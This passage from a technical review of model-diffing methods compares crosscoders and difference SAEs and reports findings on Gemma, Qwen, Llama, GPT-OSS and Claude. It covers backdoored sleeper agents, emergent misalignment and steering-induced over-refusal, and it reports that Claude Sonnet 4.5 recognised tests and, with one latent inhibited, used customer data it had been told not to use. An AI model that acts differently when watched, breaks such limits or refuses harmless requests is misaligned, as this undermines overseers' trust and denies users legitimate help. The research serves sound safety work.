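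The three clusters depend on the form of the penalty. Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector length 0.1. The penalty adds the lengths, so removing the base vector lowers it from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty were instead the length of the two vectors joined into one, it would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing the base vector would lower it by only about 0.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, February 2025) reported that this joint version produces no exclusive latents. Adding the lengths therefore builds in the assumption that some features belong to only one model, and it can produce exclusive latents even where that assumption is wrong.

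### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces one model's decoder vector to zero even though the vector could have improved the reconstruction. This comes from the same bias that makes an ordinary L1 SAE understate a latent's strength. With an activation of 1 and λ at 0.4, the best decoder strength for each model is again 0.2 below the true strength, or zero if the true strength is less than 0.2. A feature with strength 0.15 in the base model and 1 in the chat model therefore gets decoder strengths of 0 and 0.8. Its relative norm is exactly 1, so it counts as chat-only, and the base model's 0.15 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

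That feature is so weak in the base model that its true relative norm, 0.925, is already within the chat-only range. But shrinkage also moves features that are stronger in the base model into that range. A feature with strengths of 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model should have a relative norm of 0.85, which is outside the range. The penalty reduces the strengths to 0.1 and 0.8, which raises the relative norm to about 0.94.

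The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses a chat-only latent for a feature that other latents reconstruct in the base model. Suppose both models represent a feature along a direction of length 1 but don't always use it on the same texts. The clearest dictionary would have three latents for the feature: one for texts where both models use it, one for texts where only the base model does, and one for texts where only the chat model does. Two latents can reconstruct the feature equally well, as the table shows for an activation of 1, leaving out the factor λ.

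| Where the feature occurs | Active latents, three-latent dictionary | Penalty | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Shared | 2 | Base-only and chat-only | 2 |
| Chat model only | Chat-only | 1 | Chat-only | 1 |
| Base model only | Base-only | 1 | Base-only | 1 |

The two dictionaries give identical reconstructions and penalties, but the two-latent dictionary leaves a latent free for something else. Its chat-only latent is misleading, though, because the base model represents the same feature on some of the texts where the latent is active.

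In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never overlapped. Those pairs may show a real difference, since the two models could encode a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. However, readers could take "chat-only" to mean that the base model lacks the concept. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fine-tuning has made active in new contexts.

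### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are real, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat decoder vector v and asks how much of it, on average, the activations of each model contain when the latent is active. For a set of target vectors y, the multiple of the latent that fits them best is

β = Σ f(v · y) / (‖v‖² Σ f²)

where the sums run over all tokens. The researchers compute β once for the base model and once for the chat model, and then take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A latent specific to the chat model should have a ratio near 0, and a shared one should have a ratio near 1. They use a ratio because superposition can make β_base positive even for a real chat latent, if its direction overlaps with those of other features.

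Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on ten texts, and the chat model contains its feature at strength 1 in all of them. If the base model contains the feature at strength 0.3 in all ten, ν is 0.3. If the base model contains it at full strength in six and not at all in the other four, ν is 0.6. The ratio reveals a shared feature in both cases but doesn't identify the cause, so Minder and colleagues also compute it for two other targets:

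- The **error ratio** uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. It is high after complete shrinkage, because no other latent accounts for the feature in the base model.
- The **reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. It is high after latent decoupling, because other latents have put the feature into the base reconstruction.

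They count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The feature with strengths 0.3 and 1 fails because its error ratio is 0.3. The other example fails if a base-only latent supplies the feature in the six texts, because its reconstruction ratio is then 0.6. These thresholds are judgement calls, and the feature with strengths 0.15 and 1 would pass.

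### Why counting latents works better

BatchTopK limits how many latents are active across a batch but doesn't penalise the length of their decoder vectors, so it doesn't push a base vector to shrink if that vector still improves the reconstruction. It also discourages decoupling, which uses more of the limited number of active latents. In the table above, the texts where both models use the feature need one active latent in the three-latent dictionary and two in the other.

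Minder and colleagues compared the methods by training an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on a typical token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
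| Latents with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |

The L1 crosscoder produced far more chat-only latents than BatchTopK, but two-thirds of them were clearly present in the base model. BatchTopK found more latents that passed strict versions of the test. Of its latents, 301 had ratios below 0.2 but only 134 had a relative norm of at least 0.9, so many that passed fell outside its chat-only group. The relative norm is therefore a good but incomplete guide to the BatchTopK latents.

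The problem also appears in other training runs. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained a smaller L1 crosscoder, with 16,384 latents, on the same two models (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*). Minder and colleagues tested its 265 chat-only latents and found that many showed shrinkage or decoupling, though some were clearly distinct from the shared latents. Across five pairs of models, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders were false, compared with at most 13.4% in BatchTopK crosscoders.

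BatchTopK's two lowest rates, both 0%, come from a model fine-tuned on medical text and another trained further on reasoning tasks. BatchTopK found no exclusive latents for either model, so it wrongly labeled none as exclusive, but it may have missed real changes.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the relative norm identifies latents that matter for behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and those of the normal chat model, which is zero if the two match. In each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and compared the upper half with the lower half. For BatchTopK, the upper half reduced the divergence near the start of a response by 50% and the lower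 half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half.

Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead of decoder length nearly closed the gap with BatchTopK. With all their latents, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by about 78% near the start of a response and 59% over the whole response. The two crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour, but decoder length was a poor guide to which L1 latents captured it.

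### Competition for space in the dictionary

Even a latent that really belongs to only one model can be hard to interpret. In L1 crosscoders for models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were dense, meaning active on many tokens. They were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts.

The researchers reproduced the high density of exclusive latents using synthetic activations with known true features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were about equally dense. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became denser. This suggests that competition for a limited number of latents causes the high density.

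Suppose that on each token where a latent is active, it lowers the reconstruction error by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 per token, and an exclusive one by 0.6. If the shared latent is active on 1,000 tokens, the exclusive one must be active on 2,000 to lower the loss as much. A latent that responds to two unrelated features of the same model can reach that number more easily than one that responds to a single feature. This calculation gives a factor of two rather than ten, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

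BatchTopK does not remove this competition. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, more than an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removes the advantage of sharing. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the latent scaling test did not increase. Some preference for shared latents therefore seems to protect against false differences.

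Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose to relieve the competition with designated shared latents. They force a small part of the dictionary, about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, to use the same decoder vector for both models, and charge these latents a much lower penalty. With S for the designated latents and F for the rest, the penalty becomes

λ_S Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ (over S) + λ_F Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) (over F)

λ_S is between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. The formula also counts the common vector dᵢ only once, so a designated latent incurs only 5–10% of the penalty of an ordinary shared latent of the same strength. The designated latents can therefore be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The original loss favors latents that serve both models throughout the dictionary, whereas the modified loss penalizes frequent shared activity only lightly in one part of the dictionary, so that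 exclusive latents face less competition in the rest.

Exclusive latents became about as sparse as ordinary shared ones, and most of them now seemed to have a single meaning. The evidence for the second change comes from reading examples, in an informal report on two pairs of models.

Even after the change, both models in a pair had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data only when they let the two models use the same features on partly different inputs. The crosscoder then represented shared features that rarely occurred in both models at once as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. This resembles latent decoupling, so some of the symmetry may come from features that both models have. The symmetry is not inherent to the method, since the crosscoder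 by Kissane and colleagues had 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones.

### Dedicated latents for models with different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions. This lets it compare models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B this way in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the stretches of text that produced the activations.

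With an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had a decoder vector for Qwen, which made up about 11% of the combined length on average. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fixed the division of the dictionary before training. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, one group of latents can read and reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and a third both. The reconstruction errors are

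‖x_A − x̂_A(exclusive to A, shared)‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B(exclusive to B, shared)‖²

The error in model B does not affect how a latent in A's group is trained, so training cannot turn it into a shared latent. In the original design, an exclusive feature gets a dictionary slot only if it lowers the training loss more than a shared feature would. The dedicated design reserves slots that shared features cannot take and trains them to lower the loss as much as possible. But researchers have to choose how many slots to reserve, and training tends to fill them regardless of how many differences there are between the models.

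The designs were tested on synthetic data with 2,048 true concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, which were latents in an exclusive group that matched either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits because they consider a missed difference worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable as long as someone can check the candidates.

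For real models, they measured exclusivity without relying on how the crosscoder divided its latents. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's decoder vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. Latents from the dedicated groups scored 5 more often, and 1 less often, than the most exclusive latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

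A poor linear map would also raise the scores, but it should raise them for both designs, and the two designs' shared latents had almost identical scores. A high score is still evidence only about how a model represents a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama can understand a concept even if only Qwen has a distinct direction for it.

Any such comparison also depends on the shared latents lining up the two models correctly. The researchers tested this with a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without a crosscoder. They picked the shared latents closest to that direction and averaged those latents' decoder vectors for Qwen, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average produced very similar flattery. The crosscoder had not simply learned the original direction as a single latent, since no latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with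 it.

### A separate loss for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model a single false fact, may change the activations only slightly. Suppose the activation on some token is (10, 0) in the base model and (10, 0.2) in the fine-tuned one. A latent for the first coordinate lowers the total squared error by 100 + 100 = 200, while a latent for the second lowers it by 0.04. An ordinary crosscoder would therefore almost never use one of its few active latents to represent the change, even if the change controls the new behaviour.

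Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − Σ fᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ)‖²

Here x_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, and the sum covers only the latents not designated as shared. The new loss rewards a latent for predicting how the two models' activations differ, while the original loss rewards it only for helping to reconstruct each model's activations. If the new loss has a weight of 10, a latent for the small change in the example lowers the total loss by 0.04 + 0.4 = 0.44.

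That is still tiny compared with 200, so Delta-Crosscoder also sets separate limits on how many latents of each kind can be active. Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and have the larger limit. The remaining 80% have a smaller limit, so a weak change no longer competes with the strongest shared features.

The training text is also chosen to bring out the differences. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting texts. These texts made up about a tenth of the training data. The rest included the fine-tuning data where it was available. An auditor may not have that data, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

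They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. For each model, at least one of the three latents with the most extreme relative norms passed their checks, which included steering. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten.

A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms of the non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering revealed no effects. This check is useful but easy to pass, because the difference between identical models is zero on every token, so the new loss pushes each latent's two decoder vectors together. Two models that differ only in the seed of their fine-tuning would be a harder test, because their activations would differ in ways that might be unrelated to what the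 fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Training directly on the difference

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, question whether a crosscoder is needed. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on x_chat − x_base, the difference between the two models' activations for each token. Anything identical in both models cancels. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations, including everything they share. Because a difference SAE only has to reconstruct what changed, latents for the differences don't have to compete with latents for unchanged features.

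On Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE captured more of the change in behaviour than the crosscoder did. Dumas and colleagues added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence for the difference SAE and 60% for the crosscoder. Adding only the part of the difference that each method failed to reconstruct closed 30% of the gap for the difference SAE and 60% for the crosscoder, as much as the crosscoder's reconstruction had. Even a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents, one per activation dimension, closed 82% with its reconstruction, so the method's advantage does not depend on a large dictionary. The difference SAE's latents for chat-specific features were also no denser than its other latents.

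The method subtracts one model's activations from the other's, so it does not apply directly to models with different numbers of dimensions or unrelated internal coordinates. Large but uninteresting changes can also mislead it. Minder and colleagues observed that Gemma's chat model has longer activation vectors than its base model. If fine-tuning stretched every activation by 10%, an old feature of strength 10 would contribute 1 to the difference, twice as much as a new feature of strength 0.5. Latent scaling could tell the two apart, giving a ratio of 10/11, or about 0.91, for the old feature and 0 for the new one, but only if the SAE has learned a latent for the new feature.

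## What model comparisons have found and missed

A crosscoder or a difference SAE produces a list of latents that may differ between two models. Researchers still have to test whether any of them explains a difference in behaviour, and the published tests vary a lot in strength. A finding is most convincing when turning the latent up or down can both increase and decrease the behaviour, and when nobody had that behaviour in mind beforehand. Very few findings meet both conditions.

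### What chat training changed in Gemma

Minder and colleagues examined the 134 chat-only latents of their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, which they had trained on a mixture of web text and chats. Many of these latents concern things that matter in a conversation, such as whether the user wants a summary, how long the reply should be, or whether the user has left out necessary information. Pairs of similar prompts show how specific some of the latents are:

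| Latent | Prompt | Activity | Contrasting prompt | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas | 48.0 | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 0 |
| Questions about the model itself | When were you scared? | 57.1 | When are people scared? | 15.7 |
| Stereotypes | I really don't like French people! | 47.9 | How to build a bomb? | 0 |

A separate latent for harmful instructions reached 75.8 on the question about the bomb. Dumas and colleagues show that turning up either of these latents makes the chat model refuse to answer a question about making cheese, citing safety concerns in one case and harmful stereotypes in the other. Chat training therefore seems to have given Gemma several distinct triggers for refusing, although the published examples are few and the researchers picked them.

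About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's. Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by feeding the later layers of the chat model its own activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to normal chat behaviour as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific latents did. A researcher who sees only that a latent is active on template tokens cannot tell whether it represents just the format of a chat or a summary of the request, which the model may store there. Other research suggests that refusals depend on information gathered at these tokens.

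The difference SAE increased coverage more than it added new kinds of finding. When Dumas and colleagues kept only the latents that scored as fairly specific to the chat model under latent scaling, the difference SAE recovered roughly 40–60% of the gap in behaviour, depending on the cutoff, while the crosscoder levelled off at 10–20%. Even the small difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, recovered 37% and 55% at the two cutoffs.

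Both methods compared the models at layer 13, a middle layer, and may therefore miss differences that appear only in later layers, even one as basic as the model's name. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers one after another with those of the chat model and asked each hybrid who had trained it. The early hybrids' answers named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The answers identified the model as Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25.

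### Politics and copyright in models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models with different architectures: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each dedicated feature crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with about 6,550 reserved for each model. The training text for each pair was 100 million matched tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. Claude Opus 4.1 described the latents, and the researchers used steering to test those with potentially concerning descriptions.

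Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning up one of its exclusive latents made it produce propaganda in line with the Chinese Communist Party, and turning the latent down made it answer more truthfully. Narrower latents produced pro-China accounts of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama, turning up a latent for American exceptionalism changed a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but turning it down had no notable effect. The Llama result is weaker evidence because it shows that the latent can cause such claims, but not that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers.

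The researchers tested the CCP and American exceptionalism latents on 30 prompts at several strengths. Each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. To check whether the latents stood for propaganda or national pride in general, the researchers also steered the models on prompts about other countries. The answers still referred to the CCP or American superiority. These checks make the names more credible, although Claude Opus 4.1 both wrote the descriptions and rated the steered answers.

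The second pair produced a less predictable result, a latent exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B that controls its refusals of requests for copyrighted text. GPT-OSS often refuses these requests, while the DeepSeek model readily tries to comply. Turning the latent down made GPT-OSS attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it soon drifted into invented text. When the latent was turned up, the model treated a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. The same comparison found a CCP latent in the DeepSeek model and a GPT-OSS latent automatically described as "OpenAI". Steering with the "OpenAI" latent had a more specific effect than its description suggests, making the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

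Jiralerspong and Bricken say that earlier work had led them to expect the political latents, so in that case the method confirmed a suspicion without labels. Their blog post, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), nevertheless presents CCP alignment as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. The copyright latent is a better example of a discovery because they say they did not know about that difference beforehand, though anyone who had asked both models for song lyrics might have noticed it.

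The results were only partly reproducible. The researchers trained five crosscoders for Llama and Qwen, varying the seed or the share of reserved latents. All five learned a latent for CCP alignment, four learned one for American exceptionalism, and only two or three learned each of the narrower pro-China latents. An ordinary crosscoder learned a single, broad CCP latent that was less exclusive to Qwen.

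Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that most of the exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Anthropic adds that one comparison can turn up thousands of them. Some latents had clear descriptions but no consistent effect under steering, including one about Falun Gong in Qwen and one about conflicts with Native Americans in Llama. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to screen for candidates, then testing each one separately. They had not yet applied it to frontier models, and they make no claim about whether developers introduced the behaviours deliberately.

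### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, while a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Both models used the same number of parameters per token. A crosscoder for their third layers explained about 87% of the variance. Of its latents, 910 were specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 18,940 were shared.

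Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learned fewer but more specialised features, but their evidence is thin. They counted a latent as exclusive to one model if its relative decoder norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, much looser limits than the 0.1 and 0.9 that Minder and colleagues used. The norms did not fall into clear groups, so different limits could change the counts considerably. The mixture-of-experts model's exclusive latents were also active more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's were active less often, which is hard to reconcile with the mixture-of-experts features being more specialised. The researchers leave checking what the latents mean to future work.

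The shared latents are hard to interpret as well. Many had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity near zero between the two models. This would be normal even for a feature that both models have, because nothing aligns the directions that two networks trained separately from scratch use for the same feature. Chaudhari and colleagues took the low similarity as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overstates what the models share, and used designated shared latents to fix this. Such latents make more sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, since those start from the same coordinates. Comparing two dense models trained from different seeds would be a useful control, since any exclusive latents could not come from a difference in architecture.

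### Planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real models, so researchers cannot count what a method missed. Many tests therefore use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour.

Anthropic's early work on model diffing used sleeper agents, models with a backdoor that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the original model, continued its training with the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model, and looked for latents that had changed. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, which avoids the need to match two dictionaries trained from different seeds. They described the work as preliminary. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter story-writing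 model and reported that the technique also worked with a crosscoder covering all the model's layers.

Kassem and colleagues ran the broadest test, using ten model organisms and dictionaries of about 17,000 to 20,000 latents. They counted a method as successful on a model if it found a latent whose steering effects and most strongly activating texts both fitted the planted behaviour. The table shows the number of successes. DSF is the crosscoder with designated shared latents, and the last two columns are BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents.

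| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The fifth column adds up to five, though Kassem and colleagues elsewhere give the total as four. The ordinary crosscoders mostly failed on false facts and on Llama, so how easy a behaviour is to find may depend on the model.

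One of the false facts, taught to Llama through training documents, was that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. A single latent accounted for most of the change. Turning this latent up made the model talk about baking when asked unrelated questions. Steering the original model with the same latent made it endorse the claim, which it normally rejected.

The taboo model, a version of Gemma 2 9B, had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. Steering with one of its two main latents made the model more cautious, and steering with the other made it speak in riddles, but neither revealed the word. "Gold" did appear in the texts that most activated the second latent, so reading those texts revealed more than steering did.

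In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, came to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. The texts that activated the latent most strongly contained similar numbers and words about cats. Steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about a favourite animal. Steering the original model also made it express affection for dogs and elephants, so "cats" would be too narrow a name for the direction.

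Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder found a useful latent in all ten models. They call this a false-positive rate of zero, though most people would call a failure to find a useful latent a miss. They also say that in most settings only the first of the three latents they tested had a systematic effect, so many of the candidates were false positives in the usual sense. Three candidates per model are still few enough to check.

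### Averaging the differences

Finding these behaviours may not require a dictionary. A later paper led by Minder, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), averages the difference between the two models' activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. This average reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, and steering with it produces text similar to the training data. An AI agent given this information identified the purpose of the fine-tuning better than agents that could only chat with the model.

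Averaging over many tokens can reveal a shift that is undetectable on a single token. Suppose that fine-tuning on baking documents adds 0.2 along a baking direction on every token, while other differences between the models vary randomly along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the shift is twenty times as large.

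Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder's scores with the agent's best published scores. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts on which a latent was most active, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. A grader scored each inference from 1 to 5, with a 2 for identifying the general topic. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the agent on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both had perfect scores on the taboo word, and the agent did better on subliminal learning. The agent had the advantage of being able to question the model repeatedly. Even so, Delta-Crosscoder used a dictionary trained on 200 million tokens and only roughly matched an agent that used an average and some follow-up questions.

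This suggests that many planted behaviours are easy to find because of how researchers plant them. If a model trains only on baking documents, nothing in its training discourages a shift towards baking on every kind of text. Mixing in ordinary text would discourage that shift, because it would often make the model's predictions worse. A method's success on these models is therefore limited evidence that it could find a behaviour that developed as a small part of broad training.

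Averaging can also miss changes that affect only a few tokens. If a backdoor adds 2 along its own direction on one token in 10,000, its average contribution is 0.0002, far below the random variation of 0.01. A dictionary could in principle give the backdoor its own latent, but only if the text included the trigger often enough.

Some methods don't use activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looks for systematic differences in behaviour through a model's public interface, so it can compare models whose internals are secret. As the title indicates, a simple approach based on a language model is competitive. But comparing outputs can reveal only what the models do on the chosen prompts, so this method would also miss a dormant backdoor.

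### Personas behind broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an ordinary SAE to look for the cause. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, ranked the SAE's latents by how much their activity had changed, and searched about 1,000 of them. Some resembled a persona, a type of character the model can play. Steering with a single persona latent could increase or reduce the misalignment.

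The method relies on a latent that exists before fine-tuning and becomes more active afterwards. A search for latents exclusive to one model could easily miss it. When Dumas and colleagues tried something similar on the base and chat versions of Gemma, the latents they found were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including template tokens, a weaker SAE and differences between the models that were too large for the method. They also did not filter for latents with a strong effect on the behaviour, as Wang and colleagues had, a step that requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

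Fine-tuning on medical advice makes a model's medical latents more active, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by fine-tuning a second model on harmless data from the same field. Suppose a latent for medical terms rises from 1.0 to 1.6 in both fine-tuned models, while a persona latent rises from 0.1 to 0.5 only in the misaligned one. The medical latent changes more relative to the original model (0.6 against 0.4), but only the persona latent differs between the two fine-tuned models. The researchers then took the 200 latents with the largest increases in each field, preferred those that appeared in the lists for several fields, and chose among them by reading their descriptions.

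Kassem and colleagues found similar latents with Delta-Crosscoder. In each of their misaligned models, one latent increased harmful behaviour and another controlled refusals. Turning up the first also made the original model behave harmfully, so the capacity was probably there before fine-tuning. Turning it down in the misaligned model had a weaker effect. The texts that most strongly activate the "toxic persona" latent contain words from sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency trading, so the name covers a broad mixture. In models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead, so a researcher who relied on those answers could identify the misalignment and still get the training data wrong.

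A persona latent found in an already misaligned model might cause the misalignment or merely reflect it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random directions. It also tests persona separately from writing style, because earlier work on activations had found the two entangled. Otherwise, a latent that made a model sound like a villain could be mistaken for one that made it give villainous advice.

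### Comparisons before release

Developers have begun to use model diffing in system cards, which report tests of new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares snapshots of the model from different points in training, using honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as a series of emails that give it an opportunity for blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that latents for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" became more active during training. This raised the concern that Claude behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

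The researchers inhibited these latents, along with directions they had built from contrasting descriptions, such as a test and a real conversation. Claude then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some scenarios it behaved worse. In one, a company had told Claude not to train a model on certain customer data. Claude normally obeyed, but when the researchers inhibited the "fake or suspicious content" latent, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Across 50 automated audits, the strongest interventions increased concerning behaviour more than equally strong changes to random latents did.

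The effect depended heavily on the scenario. On 50 prompts testing whether Claude would sabotage research, it always said it might be in a test and never misbehaved. Inhibition raised misbehaviour to only a few per cent, compared with over 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition, which sometimes made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the improvement during training and other changes explain the rest.

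Inhibition pushes a model into an unusual state, so the researchers also studied how responses vary without it. They sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot for each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four latents predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This fits the explanation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The researchers cannot rule out that some directions combine recognising a test with behaving ethically, in which case inhibiting them would weaken both.

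Detecting that a model recognises tests is the most consequential use of model diffing so far, because it changes how one should interpret the model's other test results. Recognising a test could change Claude's behaviour without any deception, simply by reminding it of its principles. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section on unsupervised model diffing. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

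### What the text and the format hide

A comparison can find only differences that appear in the text it uses. The honeypots revealed latents related to tests, but they would probably not have revealed a change in how Claude writes poetry. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on general web pages and chats, much of them in English, so they may have missed differences that appear mainly in Chinese. Their token matching failed for fewer than 1% of texts, mostly chats with unusual characters such as emojis or curly quotation marks. These failures probably didn't affect the main findings, but they show that a comparison can lose more of one kind of text than another.

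The choice of text also affects which passages a reader sees when naming a latent. The texts that most strongly activate Kassem and colleagues' "toxic persona" latent include sexual role-play, which probably came from the general chats in the training text rather than from data about finance, medicine or sport. With a different collection of chats, the same direction might have received a different name.

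Large differences with little meaning can also keep a method from finding small ones that matter. Some of Qwen's activations have norms up to ten times the typical size, especially at the first token. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded every activation with a norm more than twice the median in its batch, because the crosscoder might otherwise have used much of its capacity on them. This is sensible, but the method then cannot find anything that appears only in those activations. The chat template raises a similar problem for Gemma, but removing template tokens would also remove much of what distinguishes the chat model.

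### Which latents get reported

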